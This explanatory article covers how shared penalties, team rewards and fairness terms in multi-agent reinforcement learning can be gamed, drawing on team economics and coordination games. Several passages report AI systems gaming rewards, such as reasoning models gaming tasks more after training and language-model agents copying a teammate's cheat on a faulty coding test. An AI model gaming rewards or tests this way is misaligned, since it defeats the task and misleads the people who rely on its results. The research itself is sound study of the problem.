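# How Learning Agents Game Shared Penalties and Fairness Rewards

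## What a reward has to do when several agents learn at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each agent acts, it receives a number, its reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. When agents affect one another, designers often add reward terms that depend on the whole group. A shared penalty takes points from every member for a bad group result, whoever caused it. A fairness term adds points as the members' outcomes become more equal. Both can backfire, because agents can avoid a penalty by doing nothing and can make outcomes more equal by making whoever is ahead worse off.

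When there is only one agent, a reward function turns each situation and action into a number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each situation, or the probability that it takes each one. Training looks for the policy that brings the most reward over time, usually counting later rewards a little less than early ones.

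The standard mathematics for this assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed. A second learner breaks that assumption, because its behaviour changes as it learns. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, turned to a structure that game theorists had studied since the 1950s. In a Markov game the environment is in some state *s*, every agent picks an action, and the state and the actions together fix the odds of the next state and the reward of each agent. For agent *i* in a group of *n*:

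rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

In this notation, each agent's reward depends on the actions of all the agents, so agent *i* can gain or lose because of something agent *j* did. The notation covers everything from pure rivalry to pure teamwork, but Littman worked out only the case of two players with exactly opposed interests, and he acknowledged that this left out cooperation.

### Individual rewards, team rewards and the terms designers add

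An individual reward counts only what the agent itself gains. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a game in which two agents each earn one point for every apple they collect. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the game for a while. Hits earn no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents that had learned among scarce apples fired often, because removing the rival left them all the apples. Agents fired less where apples were plentiful.

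A team reward is one number, computed from the group's result, that every agent receives. Wolfpack, another game by Leibo and colleagues, uses something close to a team reward. When one of the two wolves catches the prey, both receive the same reward if the other is nearby. Raising that reward, or widening the area that counts as nearby, led to more captures with both wolves present.

Sharing the reward removes the motive for attacking a teammate, but a shared reward doesn't show what each agent contributed. An agent can learn to do little because its teammates already earn the reward (the "lazy agent" problem). A team total is also the same whether the gains go to everyone or to one member.

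These gaps are much of the reason the extra terms appeal to designers. A designer who can see a traffic jam or an emptied fishery, but not which agent caused it, can still penalize every agent for the damage, which gives each one some reason to avoid adding to it. A designer who cares how the total is divided can also build that into the reward, for instance through inequity aversion, which subtracts points from an agent for being ahead of or behind the others.

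A reward also has to be easy to learn from. As Booth, Knox and colleagues point out, the true measure of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and agents learn badly from so little information. Experts therefore replace it with denser rewards, usually found by trial and error. A penalty for every collision gives an agent feedback many times in a run, while a score for the whole fleet's performance comes only once.

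### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All these terms are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome the designer wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that hard optimisation of a proxy tends to produce perverse results. In machine learning, such results are usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the latter as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three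 targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so better learning can make the outcome worse. Recent work on language models is consistent with this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

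### What other learners change

The boat's circling did other people no harm beyond a wasted experiment. In a group, one agent's gain can be another's loss, as with the beam in Gathering, and an agent can also profit from a rule that governs all of them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set output and prices by a known optimisation procedure. An owner of power lines or plants can move prices in its own favour by carefully choosing when to do maintenance, because it knows in advance how the system will respond. Enron did this legally.

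Rewarding agents for a group result also allows free riding, in which an agent takes a share of the result but leaves the work to others. Suppose ten agents split the value of their output equally, and one stops working, so that its value falls by 10. The idle agent loses only 1 and avoids all of its own effort. A penalty shared in the same way has the same weakness, because a careless agent bears only a tenth of the damage it does.

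Agents can also, without agreeing to, settle into a pattern that defeats the designer's purpose and that none could produce alone, such as a high price that every seller keeps to. Gaming can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that, in coding tasks with a faulty test, 7 per cent of language-model agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

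Some group failures involve no opportunism. Manheim describes "accidental steering", in which several agents raise a measure that tracks the goal only up to a limit. Past that limit, further gains on the measure harm the goal. If the limit is 10 and each of four agents adds 3, their total of 12 exceeds it, although each agent's contribution would have been harmless alone.

### Telling a faulty reward from failed learning

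When a group of agents behaves badly, often the agents have failed to learn rather than gamed the reward. Littman warned that two agents training together by Q-learning, a standard method, are prone to "locking up", where both settle on mediocre behaviour and neither improves. The right repair depends on the cause, because a better learner can fix a failure to learn but will only exploit a bad reward more thoroughly.

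To distinguish gaming from a learning failure, one can compute the reward, exactly as the designer wrote it, for both the behaviour the agents showed and the behaviour the designer intended. If the observed behaviour scores higher, the agents are gaming the reward, and the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, the agents missed a higher-scoring behaviour, which is ordinarily a learning failure.

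Groups need one further check, because all the agents can end up with low scores through a series of changes that each benefited the agent making it. The check is whether any single agent, starting from the intended behaviour, would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If none would, the intended behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, and the failure to reach it is a learning problem. If one would, even though the group's total score falls, the reward encourages free riding and is again at fault.

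*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the comparison a formal basis. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the proxy ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. In its example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1, but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and has a true value of 2.

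Skalse and colleagues also prove that if policies may include any mixture of random choices, no proxy is safe in this sense unless it or the true reward is constant. Since nearly every reward can be gamed in principle, a claim that agents gamed one must be based on how their actual behaviour scored and on a standard for what counts as a bad outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the point about needing a standard and calls for a threshold on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a later version of that definition, in which the threshold is the performance of a reference policy. Here, the reference is the intended behaviour.

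Earlier work has checked the written reward itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

A small example shows why the arithmetic is worth doing. Two warehouse robots, A and B, have pallets to clear. If both carry, they clear pallets worth 12. A robot working alone clears only 4, because most pallets need two, and carrying costs each robot that does it 5 in energy and wear. The designer wants both to carry, and might write the reward in any of these ways:

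- **Own share:** each robot receives half the value cleared, less its own costs.
- **Team reward:** each robot receives the full value cleared, less the costs of both.
- **Team reward with shared penalty:** as above, but both robots also lose 2 for every damaged pallet, whoever dropped it. A robot that carries damages one pallet on average.

Each cell gives A's reward and then B's.

| Behaviour | Own share | Team reward | Team reward with shared penalty |
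|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| A carries, B idle | −3, 2 | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| A idle, B carries | 2, −3 | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Both idle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both robots stand idle after training. Their behavior would look the same to an observer under all three rewards, but it would have a different cause under each.

With the shared penalty, idleness scores 0 and the intended work scores −2. The designer meant the penalty to make the robots careful, but they have gamed the reward by staying still, which avoids dropping anything. Any penalty below 1 per pallet would make joint carrying score highest again.

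Under the plain team reward, each robot scores 2 if both carry, 0 if both idle, and −1 if only one carries. The reward doesn't favour idling together, so a pair that ends up idle has failed to learn. This can easily happen, because idling is the better choice for each robot as long as its partner carries less than one time in four. Both idling is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is both carrying, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that such games may have more than one. Game theorists call this pattern a Stag Hunt. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes the motive for defecting as fear, since an agent can never get more by defecting than it would from mutual cooperation but may defect anyway in case its partner does. A designer could still help by reducing the loss to a lone carrier, even though the reward already ranks the outcomes correctly.

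The own-share reward produces free riding. If both robots carry, each gets 1. If B stops, B gets 2 and A gets −3, so A stops too and both end on 0. Each robot raised its own reward by stopping, but the total fell from 2 to 0. This is a social dilemma in the strict sense, because each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the Stag Hunt.

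Training records alone will not always show which case applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises logging the real measures of a task separately from the reward, because reward that rises while real results do not indicates reward hacking. This would expose the robots under the shared penalty, but it would not distinguish free riding from a learning failure, since reward and real results both end up low in either case. Telling those two apart requires checking whether an agent would gain by changing its behavior alone.

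A fairness term can change why robots stay idle without getting them to work. For example, the own-share reward could include a bonus for each robot whenever the two scores are equal. If the bonus is larger than 1, a robot that stops carrying to free ride loses more than it gains. But two idle robots also have equal scores and collect the bonus, so neither will start work alone. The pallets still don't get moved, but the cause is now a learning failure rather than free riding.

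## Group penalties in the economics of teams, from 1982

The warehouse robots' free riding under the own-share reward is an example of what economists call "moral hazard in teams". It arises wherever a manager can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard theory in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He proved that no rule for dividing the whole output among the members can make all of them work efficiently. He then showed that a penalty on the whole group can do so if the members forfeit output when the team falls short.

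### Why no division of the output is enough

Suppose a team has *n* members. Member *i* chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs it vᵢ(aᵢ), and together the efforts produce an output *x*, measured in money. A sharing rule pays member *i* an amount sᵢ(x). The payment can depend only on *x*, because nobody can observe individual effort. The rule balances the budget if the payments always add up to the output:

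s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x

Efficient efforts make output minus the total cost of effort as large as possible. At that point, each member's last bit of effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

A member that cares only about its own pay and effort stops somewhere else, at the point where the last bit of effort adds as much to its *share* as it costs:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

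Both conditions hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so each member's pay must rise by 1 whenever output rises by 1. In a team of four, total pay would have to rise by 4 for every extra unit of output, but a balanced budget allows it to rise by only 1.

A small example shows the size of the loss. Four agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs an agent e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is *e*. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, so the efficient effort is 1 per agent. Output is then 4, effort costs 4 × 0.5 = 2, and net welfare is 2. If the agents share output equally, each receives only 0.25 per unit of its own effort, so each stops at an effort of 0.25. Output falls to 1, effort costs 4 × 0.03125 = 0.125, and net welfare is 0.875. Every agent would prefer that all four chose an effort of 1, since each would then net 0.5 instead of about 0.22. But whatever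 the others do, effort beyond 0.25 costs an agent more than its share of the output it adds.

The calculation with slopes assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof, shows that a sudden jump in pay at some threshold doesn't help as long as the budget balances. Suppose a balanced rule did hold all four agents at an effort of 1. Any one of them could cut its effort to 0.9, which saves it 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 and lowers output from 4 to 3.9. To deter that, the agent's pay must be at least 0.095 lower at an output of 3.9 than at 4. Since nobody knows who slacked, the same must be true for all four agents, so their total pay must fall by at least 0.38. But a balanced rule hands out exactly what the team produces, so total pay falls by only 0.1.

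Budget balance constrains a partnership that pays its members in money, but not the designer of a simulation, where a reward is only a number. The designer can credit each of the four agents with the whole output of 4, or 16 in all. Each agent then gains 1 for every unit it adds and will choose an effort of 1. Holmström's theorem therefore has little bearing on agents that each receive the full team reward, although they may still become lazy agents. It applies directly to agents that divide a fixed sum among themselves.

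### The group penalty and its other equilibria

Holmström's remedy was to let the team lose more than the missing output. In Border's version, the designer sets a target equal to the efficient output and promises each member a bonus larger than that member's cost of efficient effort. Everyone receives the bonus if output reaches the target, but nobody receives anything if it falls even slightly short. Economists call this a forcing contract.

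In the four-agent case, let each agent receive 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. When all four choose an effort of 1, each nets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that does any less brings output below 4 and loses its pay, so the best it can then get is 0, by doing nothing. An agent that does more adds to its costs and receives no more pay. Full effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but there are others, including these:

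| Efforts of the four agents | Output | Net gain of each agent | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7, 1.3, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.755, 0.155, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.91 |
| 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4 | 1, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent at 1.3 does nearly twice as much as the agent at 0.7. Its effort costs 1.3²/2 = 0.845, which leaves it 0.155 of its payment. If it eased off, it would get nothing. The other agent's effort costs only 0.245, and it has no reason to do more. The same reasoning holds for any set of efforts that adds up to exactly 4, as long as no agent puts in more than about 1.41, where the cost of effort equals the whole payment. One agent can even do nothing and collect its full pay, as in the third row.

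When nobody works, a single agent would have to supply an effort of 4 to reach the target, at a cost of 8 for a payment of 1, so it stays idle. This outcome is worse than equal sharing, which produced a net welfare of 0.875. By the test set out earlier, it is a learning failure. Agents can easily fall into it because each gains by working only if the other three together supply at least about 2.59.

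The designer can limit the uneven outcomes by paying a smaller bonus. With a bonus of 0.55, no agent will put in more than about 1.05, so none can earn it with less than about 0.85. The idle equilibrium remains, though, and even when everyone works fully, the agents receive only 2.2 of the 4 they produce.

### Who keeps the forfeited output

A group penalty also needs somebody to enforce it. Suppose one of the four agents slacks completely and output comes to 3. The members would all be better off dividing the 3 among themselves than giving it up, and if they expect to do so, the threat won't deter slacking. Holmström made an outside party, the principal, the enforcer, and saw this as an advantage that firms with a separate owner have over partnerships.

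Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), however, argued in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that the owner has a moral hazard problem too, because the owner gains when the team fails. In the four-agent case, an owner who pays each agent 1 for reaching the target is left with nothing. Suppose the owner secretly offers one agent a bribe of 1 to reduce its effort from 1 to 0.99. Output falls to 3.99, the team misses the target, and the owner keeps 2.99 after paying the bribe. The bribed agent has replaced its lost pay and saved a little effort, while the other three have each spent 0.5 on effort for no pay. If they expect this, they won't work, and the equilibrium in which everyone works disappears. Smaller bonuses don't remove the owner's temptation. If each bonus is 0.55, an honest owner keeps 1.8, while one that bribes an agent with 0.55 keeps 3.44.

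Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason firms supervise their workers more often than they use group penalties, even though penalties would save the expense of supervision. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, accepted that the principal may have a reason to cheat, worked out when it can, and designed a payment scheme for the principal that removes that reason. The objection matters little for penalties inside a simulation, because the lost points go to nobody. It would matter for, say, an online marketplace that fined the automated sellers using it and kept the money.

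Others looked for ways to keep the money in the team. Rasmusen (1987) showed that a balanced budget can work if the members dislike risk. Under his "massacre" contract, a shortfall means a penalty for every member except one, chosen at random, who receives what the others lose. The team loses only the missing output, but a member who dislikes risk would give up a lot to avoid the lottery. This would not help with most learning agents, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and ignores how much it varies.

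Measuring more than one dimension of output is more promising. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, considers output with *m* dimensions. It finds that an efficient rule with a balanced budget and limits on members' losses generally exists if and only if the total number of choices made by all *n* members, divided by *n* − 1, is less than *m*. Four agents that each choose one level of effort give 4/3, so two measures would generally be enough. With enough measures, there is no shortfall that every member could have caused alone, so the rule can clear at least one member and pay it what the others forfeit. Designers later gave learning agents difference rewards, which are also meant to separate one agent's contribution from the rest.

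### Charging every polluter for all the pollution

Rain washes fertiliser and soil off many farms into the same stream. A regulator can measure what is in the water but usually can't afford to measure what left each farm. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied Holmström's idea to this problem, and her 1988 journal version became the starting point for a long series of experiments. Her proposal makes each farm's payment depend on the pollution in the stream, *x*, compared with a target, x̄:

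- **At or above the target:** farm *i* pays tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ.
- **Below the target:** farm *i* pays tᵢ(x − x̄), which is negative and therefore a subsidy.

The regulator can use the rate *t* alone (a tax that turns into a subsidy), the fixed penalty *k* alone, or both. The rate gives a farm the right incentive if the farm pays for the full harm of each extra unit of pollution. Each farm then cuts pollution until the next cut would cost more than the harm it prevents, and has no reason to leave the work to its neighbours. With the fixed penalty, a farm that cuts a little more lowers the chance that the whole group misses the target, because rainfall makes pollution partly random. The regulator sets *k* so that the lower risk is worth the cost of cutting pollution by the efficient amount. In the four-agent game, by contrast, effort beyond the target was wasted.

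Under both versions, the regulator needs a lot of information. Segerson pointed out that it would have to know each farm's costs, the damage from pollution and how each farm's actions affect the stream, which would require a model of every watershed.

She also saw a danger in the subsidy. Every farm is paid for the group's entire reduction, so total payments can far exceed the benefit. Suppose there are four farms and each unit of pollution does 10 of damage. If pollution is 5 units below the target, society gains 50, but each farm receives 50 and the regulator pays out 200. A farm acting alone still stops at the right point, because one more unit of abatement earns it 10, which equals the damage prevented. But if the four agree to act together, one more unit earns them 40 in total, so they will spend up to 40 to prevent 10 of damage.

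### What people did in the laboratory

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) reports nine experiments with 408 students at New York University. In most of them, groups of six acted as a firm's workers for 25 rounds under one pay rule and then 25 under another. In each round, each student chose a number *e* from 0 to 100 to represent effort, at a cost of e²/100. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit sold for 1.5. Students saw their own number and the group's output but not one another's choices.

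The efficient effort in this set-up is 75. Under equal sharing, a student gets back a sixth of 1.5, or 0.25, for each unit of effort, so the best choice is an effort of 12.5, whatever the others do. Expected group profit is then 103, compared with 337.5 at the efficient effort. In the groups that began with equal sharing, average effort started at about 35 and fell to about 19 by the last round. Students were more cooperative than the theory predicts, but their effort was still falling towards the predicted level when the experiment ended.

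The group penalty designed for efficient effort set the output target at 450. If the six students reached it, they shared all the revenue; otherwise, each received a token wage of about 1. As in the four-agent case, everybody idling is also an equilibrium, because one student working alone at the maximum effort of 100, with the best possible luck, would bring output to only 140. Groups that had first played 25 rounds of equal sharing put in less effort under the penalty, in almost every round, than groups that started with it. Nalbantian and Schotter also split the firm into two competing teams and made the losing team pay the winning one, which produced higher average output than any of their target schemes. Monitoring individual workers also produced high effort, but only when the chance of catching a shirker was high.

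Group charges did better in later experiments. Spraggon's *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (a 1998 working paper, published as a journal article in 2002) tested four contracts in a design based on Nalbantian and Schotter's. Some were forcing contracts with several equilibria, and others followed Segerson's proposal and had only one. Spraggon found that contracts of this general kind could bring a group to its target without monitoring or competing teams, and that this held under uncertainty and with experienced subjects.

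None of the four contracts made each person choose the efficient action, so groups reached the target with some people doing too much and others too little. Someone who did exactly what the designer wanted could still face a heavy fine. In a separate analysis, *Individual Decision Making in Exogenous Targeting Instrument Experiments*, Spraggon (2002) classed 66.7 per cent of subjects as maximising their own payoff, 27.8 per cent as pursuing some other preference and 5.6 per cent as choosing at random. Where the best choice wasn't the obvious one, people tended to start with the obvious one and move towards the best.

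Group penalties work less well when members differ. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, Spraggon (2003) ran six sessions with groups of unequal members. The groups could still reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. A designer who looked only at the group's total would think the charge had worked.

Neighbouring farmers can make plans together, but none of this work tested the effect of that. *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2002) compared Segerson's three schemes and let the subjects talk in half of the sessions. Talking was free, and promises weren't binding. Without talk, the tax and subsidy brought groups to the pollution target, although individuals again didn't comply, while the fixed penalty and the combined scheme missed it. Talk reversed the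 ranking. The fixed penalty and the combined scheme became notably more useful, and the tax and subsidy became ineffective because groups cut pollution far more than they should have. The journal article that followed, *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006), also found that communication made fixed fines more efficient and the tax and subsidy less so.

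The improvement under the fixed penalty makes sense if talk helps people settle on the good equilibrium out of several. Vossler and colleagues described the result under the subsidy as "gross overcompliance", and thought the differences between the schemes probably came from their marginal incentives. The overcompliance looks very much like collusion. Each individual faced the same rule with and without talk, and a group that agreed to maximise its joint income would cut pollution too far, as the four farms would. This doesn't prove that subjects explicitly planned to exploit the subsidy, but it is hard to see why else talk would push them past the target under this scheme.

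Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, found open collusion in a related setting. The Groves mechanism bases a manager's pay partly on what the other managers report, in a way that makes honest reporting each manager's best choice if they all act separately. When subjects could communicate anonymously, they settled into stable collusion and drove up the company's pay bill. Under profit sharing, which is worse in theory, communication improved coordination, and headquarters ended up better off than under the Groves mechanism.

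One way to remove the temptation is to drop the subsidy. Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer (2016) included such a tax in an experiment with 156 students in groups of six. The students' firms paid a tax equal to the damage from each unit of pollution above an announced target. A group would gain nothing from the tax by going below the target, even if its members talked to each other. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a regulator that imposes a collective tax only if voluntary cuts fall short. The threat of the tax can produce abatement at the lowest cost, but whether that is the only equilibrium depends on the tax's design and on whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

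## Early learning agents: penalties that hide the best plan, from 1998

The workers in the economic models know the pay rule and can work out their best effort. A learning agent usually starts without that knowledge and has to estimate what each action is worth from the rewards it receives. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of learning agents that both receive the same reward. Since each agent gets the full amount, Holmström's theorem about dividing output doesn't apply, and neither agent gains by shirking. The pairs could still settle on a poor plan, because the penalties they received while learning made the best plan look bad.

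### The penalty game

Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions at the same time. Both then receive the amount in the matching cell, where *k* is zero or negative.

| | B: left | B: middle | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **A: middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: right** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

Both agents receive 10 if they choose the same outer action and 2 if they both choose the middle one. If they choose different outer actions, each loses *k*. All three matches are Nash equilibria, but the designer wants one of the two that give 10.

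The agents learn by a simple form of Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each of its own actions is worth, and after every round it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward *r*:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. An agent chooses almost at random at first, then gradually favours the actions with higher estimates. Each estimate therefore starts close to the action's average reward against a partner that is also choosing at random. That average is (10 + 0 + *k*)/3 for an outer action and (0 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, for the middle action. The two are equal when *k* is −8, and the middle action looks better when *k* is lower. When *k* is −100, an outer action averages −30.

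Both agents then switch to the middle action, and their new experience reinforces the choice, because when the partner chooses the middle, an outer action yields 0 and the middle yields 2. Claus and Boutilier considered this outcome virtually certain at a penalty of −100. In their simulations, averaged over 100 trials, the chance of reaching one of the best matches fell as the penalty grew.

The best plan looks good to an agent only if its partner is very reliable. Suppose B splits its choices equally between middle and right when it doesn't play left. With *k* at −100, A's average payoff is higher for left than for middle only if B plays left more than about 84 per cent of the time.

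Agents that could see each other's actions did little better at avoiding this trap than agents that ignored their partners. Claus and Boutilier tested "joint action learners", which estimate the value of every pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that left with left gives a reward of 10. But to choose its own action, it weights those values by how often its partner has taken each action in the past, which brings back much the same averages. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar limit in newer methods that train agents with an evaluator that has access to everyone's actions. The evaluator has the information about the best joint action, but the separate agents can't use it effectively.

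### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's second game has a single best outcome, but the agents move toward a worse one step by step. The layout here follows a 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*.

| | B: a | B: b | B: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

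Against a random partner, A's actions a, b and c average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, and B's average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore start with c, which gives them 5. While B stays on c, A finds that b earns 6 and switches to it. B then switches to b as well, which raises the reward to 7. Either agent would now get −30 by trying a alone, so they can get the reward of 11 only if both switch to a at once.

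Claus and Boutilier proved that agents of both kinds will almost surely end up in some equilibrium if they explore less and less over time and meet a few other conditions. That equilibrium may not be the best one. Reaching it may also be slow, because agents that explore less take longer over each step of a climb like this one.

### Relative overgeneralization

The name for this problem, relative overgeneralization, came from a neighbouring field. Wiegand (2003) used it in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, which studied programs that evolve the parts of a solution in separate populations and score each part by how well it works with parts from the others. In such programs, according to *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, averaging over partners favoured "jacks-of-all-trades", parts that did reasonably well with almost anything,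 over parts that were excellent with the right partner. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define relative overgeneralization for learning agents as preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse one does better against arbitrary partners.

They add that this requires at least three actions per agent. With two actions, if both mismatches carry the same penalty, it lowers each action's average reward equally, and the action that leads to the better match keeps the higher average. This was true of the two warehouse robots under the plain team reward. A partner that acts at random carries half the time, so carrying averages 0.5 and idling averages −0.5.

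Relative overgeneralization is a learning failure. Under the reward as written, agents that match on the middle get 2 each and agents that match on the left get 10, whatever the size of *k*. Neither agent could gain by switching away from the left match on its own. The reward matches the designer's ranking of the outcomes, but the agents missed the best one. The warehouse robots also avoided a shared penalty by doing something safe, standing still, but they were gaming their reward, because idling scored higher than the intended work.

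A designer who sees agents choosing conflicting actions might raise the penalty for it. In the penalty game, a higher penalty doesn't change the best plan's payoff, but it makes that plan harder for the agents to find.

### Learning with more optimism

Claus and Boutilier also tried changing how joint action learners explore, with *k* at −10. In the simplest version, each agent valued an action as if its partner would choose the best reply. Left and right both looked worth 10, but the agents had no way to agree on one. Two agents that pick left or right at random choose differently half the time and average 0, less than the 2 they would get if both chose the middle. A second version scaled each value by how likely the partner seemed to be to make the matching choice, and it reached one of the best matches every time. A third, which mixed optimistic values with ordinary averages, also did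 so every time and earned more while learning. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary, and thought little could be done for agents that don't observe their partners.

Later researchers found methods for such agents. In 2000 Lauer and Riedmiller proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an agent in effect remembers the best result each action has brought and ignores the worse ones. This works in the climbing game as long as the rewards are fixed. Matignon and colleagues describe a variant in which the reward when both agents choose b is either 14 or 0, with equal chances. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best result will value b at 14 and prefer it to the action that can bring 11. Lenient learning is a compromise in which agents overlook bad results early on, when their partners are still choosing poorly, and later give more weight to the average.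 Wei and Luke compared their version with several other methods and found it in the top rank more often than any of them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most of these methods were rules of thumb, and put optimism on a firmer mathematical footing. Instead of the plain average of the reward *r*, their agents use a measure that gives extra weight to high outcomes:

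(1/β) · log(average of e^(βr))

A larger β makes the agent more optimistic, and a β close to 0 gives the ordinary average. With β at 1 and *k* at −100, an outer action in the penalty game has a value of about 8.9 against a random partner and the middle action has 1.1, so the penalty has almost no effect on the comparison. In tests on cooperative tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that their agents coordinated more reliably than ordinary learners and earlier optimistic ones. However, these agents too would overrate some chance rewards. At the same β, a coin toss between 14 and 0 has a value of about 13.3, so they would choose it over a certain 11.

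Researchers still use both 1998 games as tests. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes the penalty game at five settings from 0 to −100, and *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to check whether agents can escape a poor equilibrium.

### Difference rewards

Because a team reward doesn't show what each agent contributed, it is hard to learn from in a large group even without a penalty. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, replaced the team reward with what they called "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The more common name is now the difference reward. If G is the group's result and cᵢ is a default action for agent *i*, such as staying at home, the agent receives:

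Dᵢ = G(a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − G(a₁, …, cᵢ, …, aₙ)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. Any such change that raises the agent's reward also raises the group's result. A team reward has this property too, but the difference reward also removes much of the variation that other agents cause in the agent's reward.

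Wolpert and colleagues tested it on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur had introduced in 1994. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group. This value peaks at about 2.21, when six agents come, but there are four times as many agents as needed to put six on every night. The best plan sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing, for a weekly total of about 13.24.

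They compared three rewards:

- **Equal division:** the agents that attend a night split its value equally.
- **Team reward:** every agent receives the total for the week.
- **Difference reward:** each agent receives the week's total minus what the total would have been if it hadn't gone to the bar.

After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the group's average result was 3.25 under equal division, 6.01 under the team reward and 13.05 under the difference reward. Groups with the team reward eventually reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as groups with the difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night had any value, they took five times as long as groups with the difference reward.

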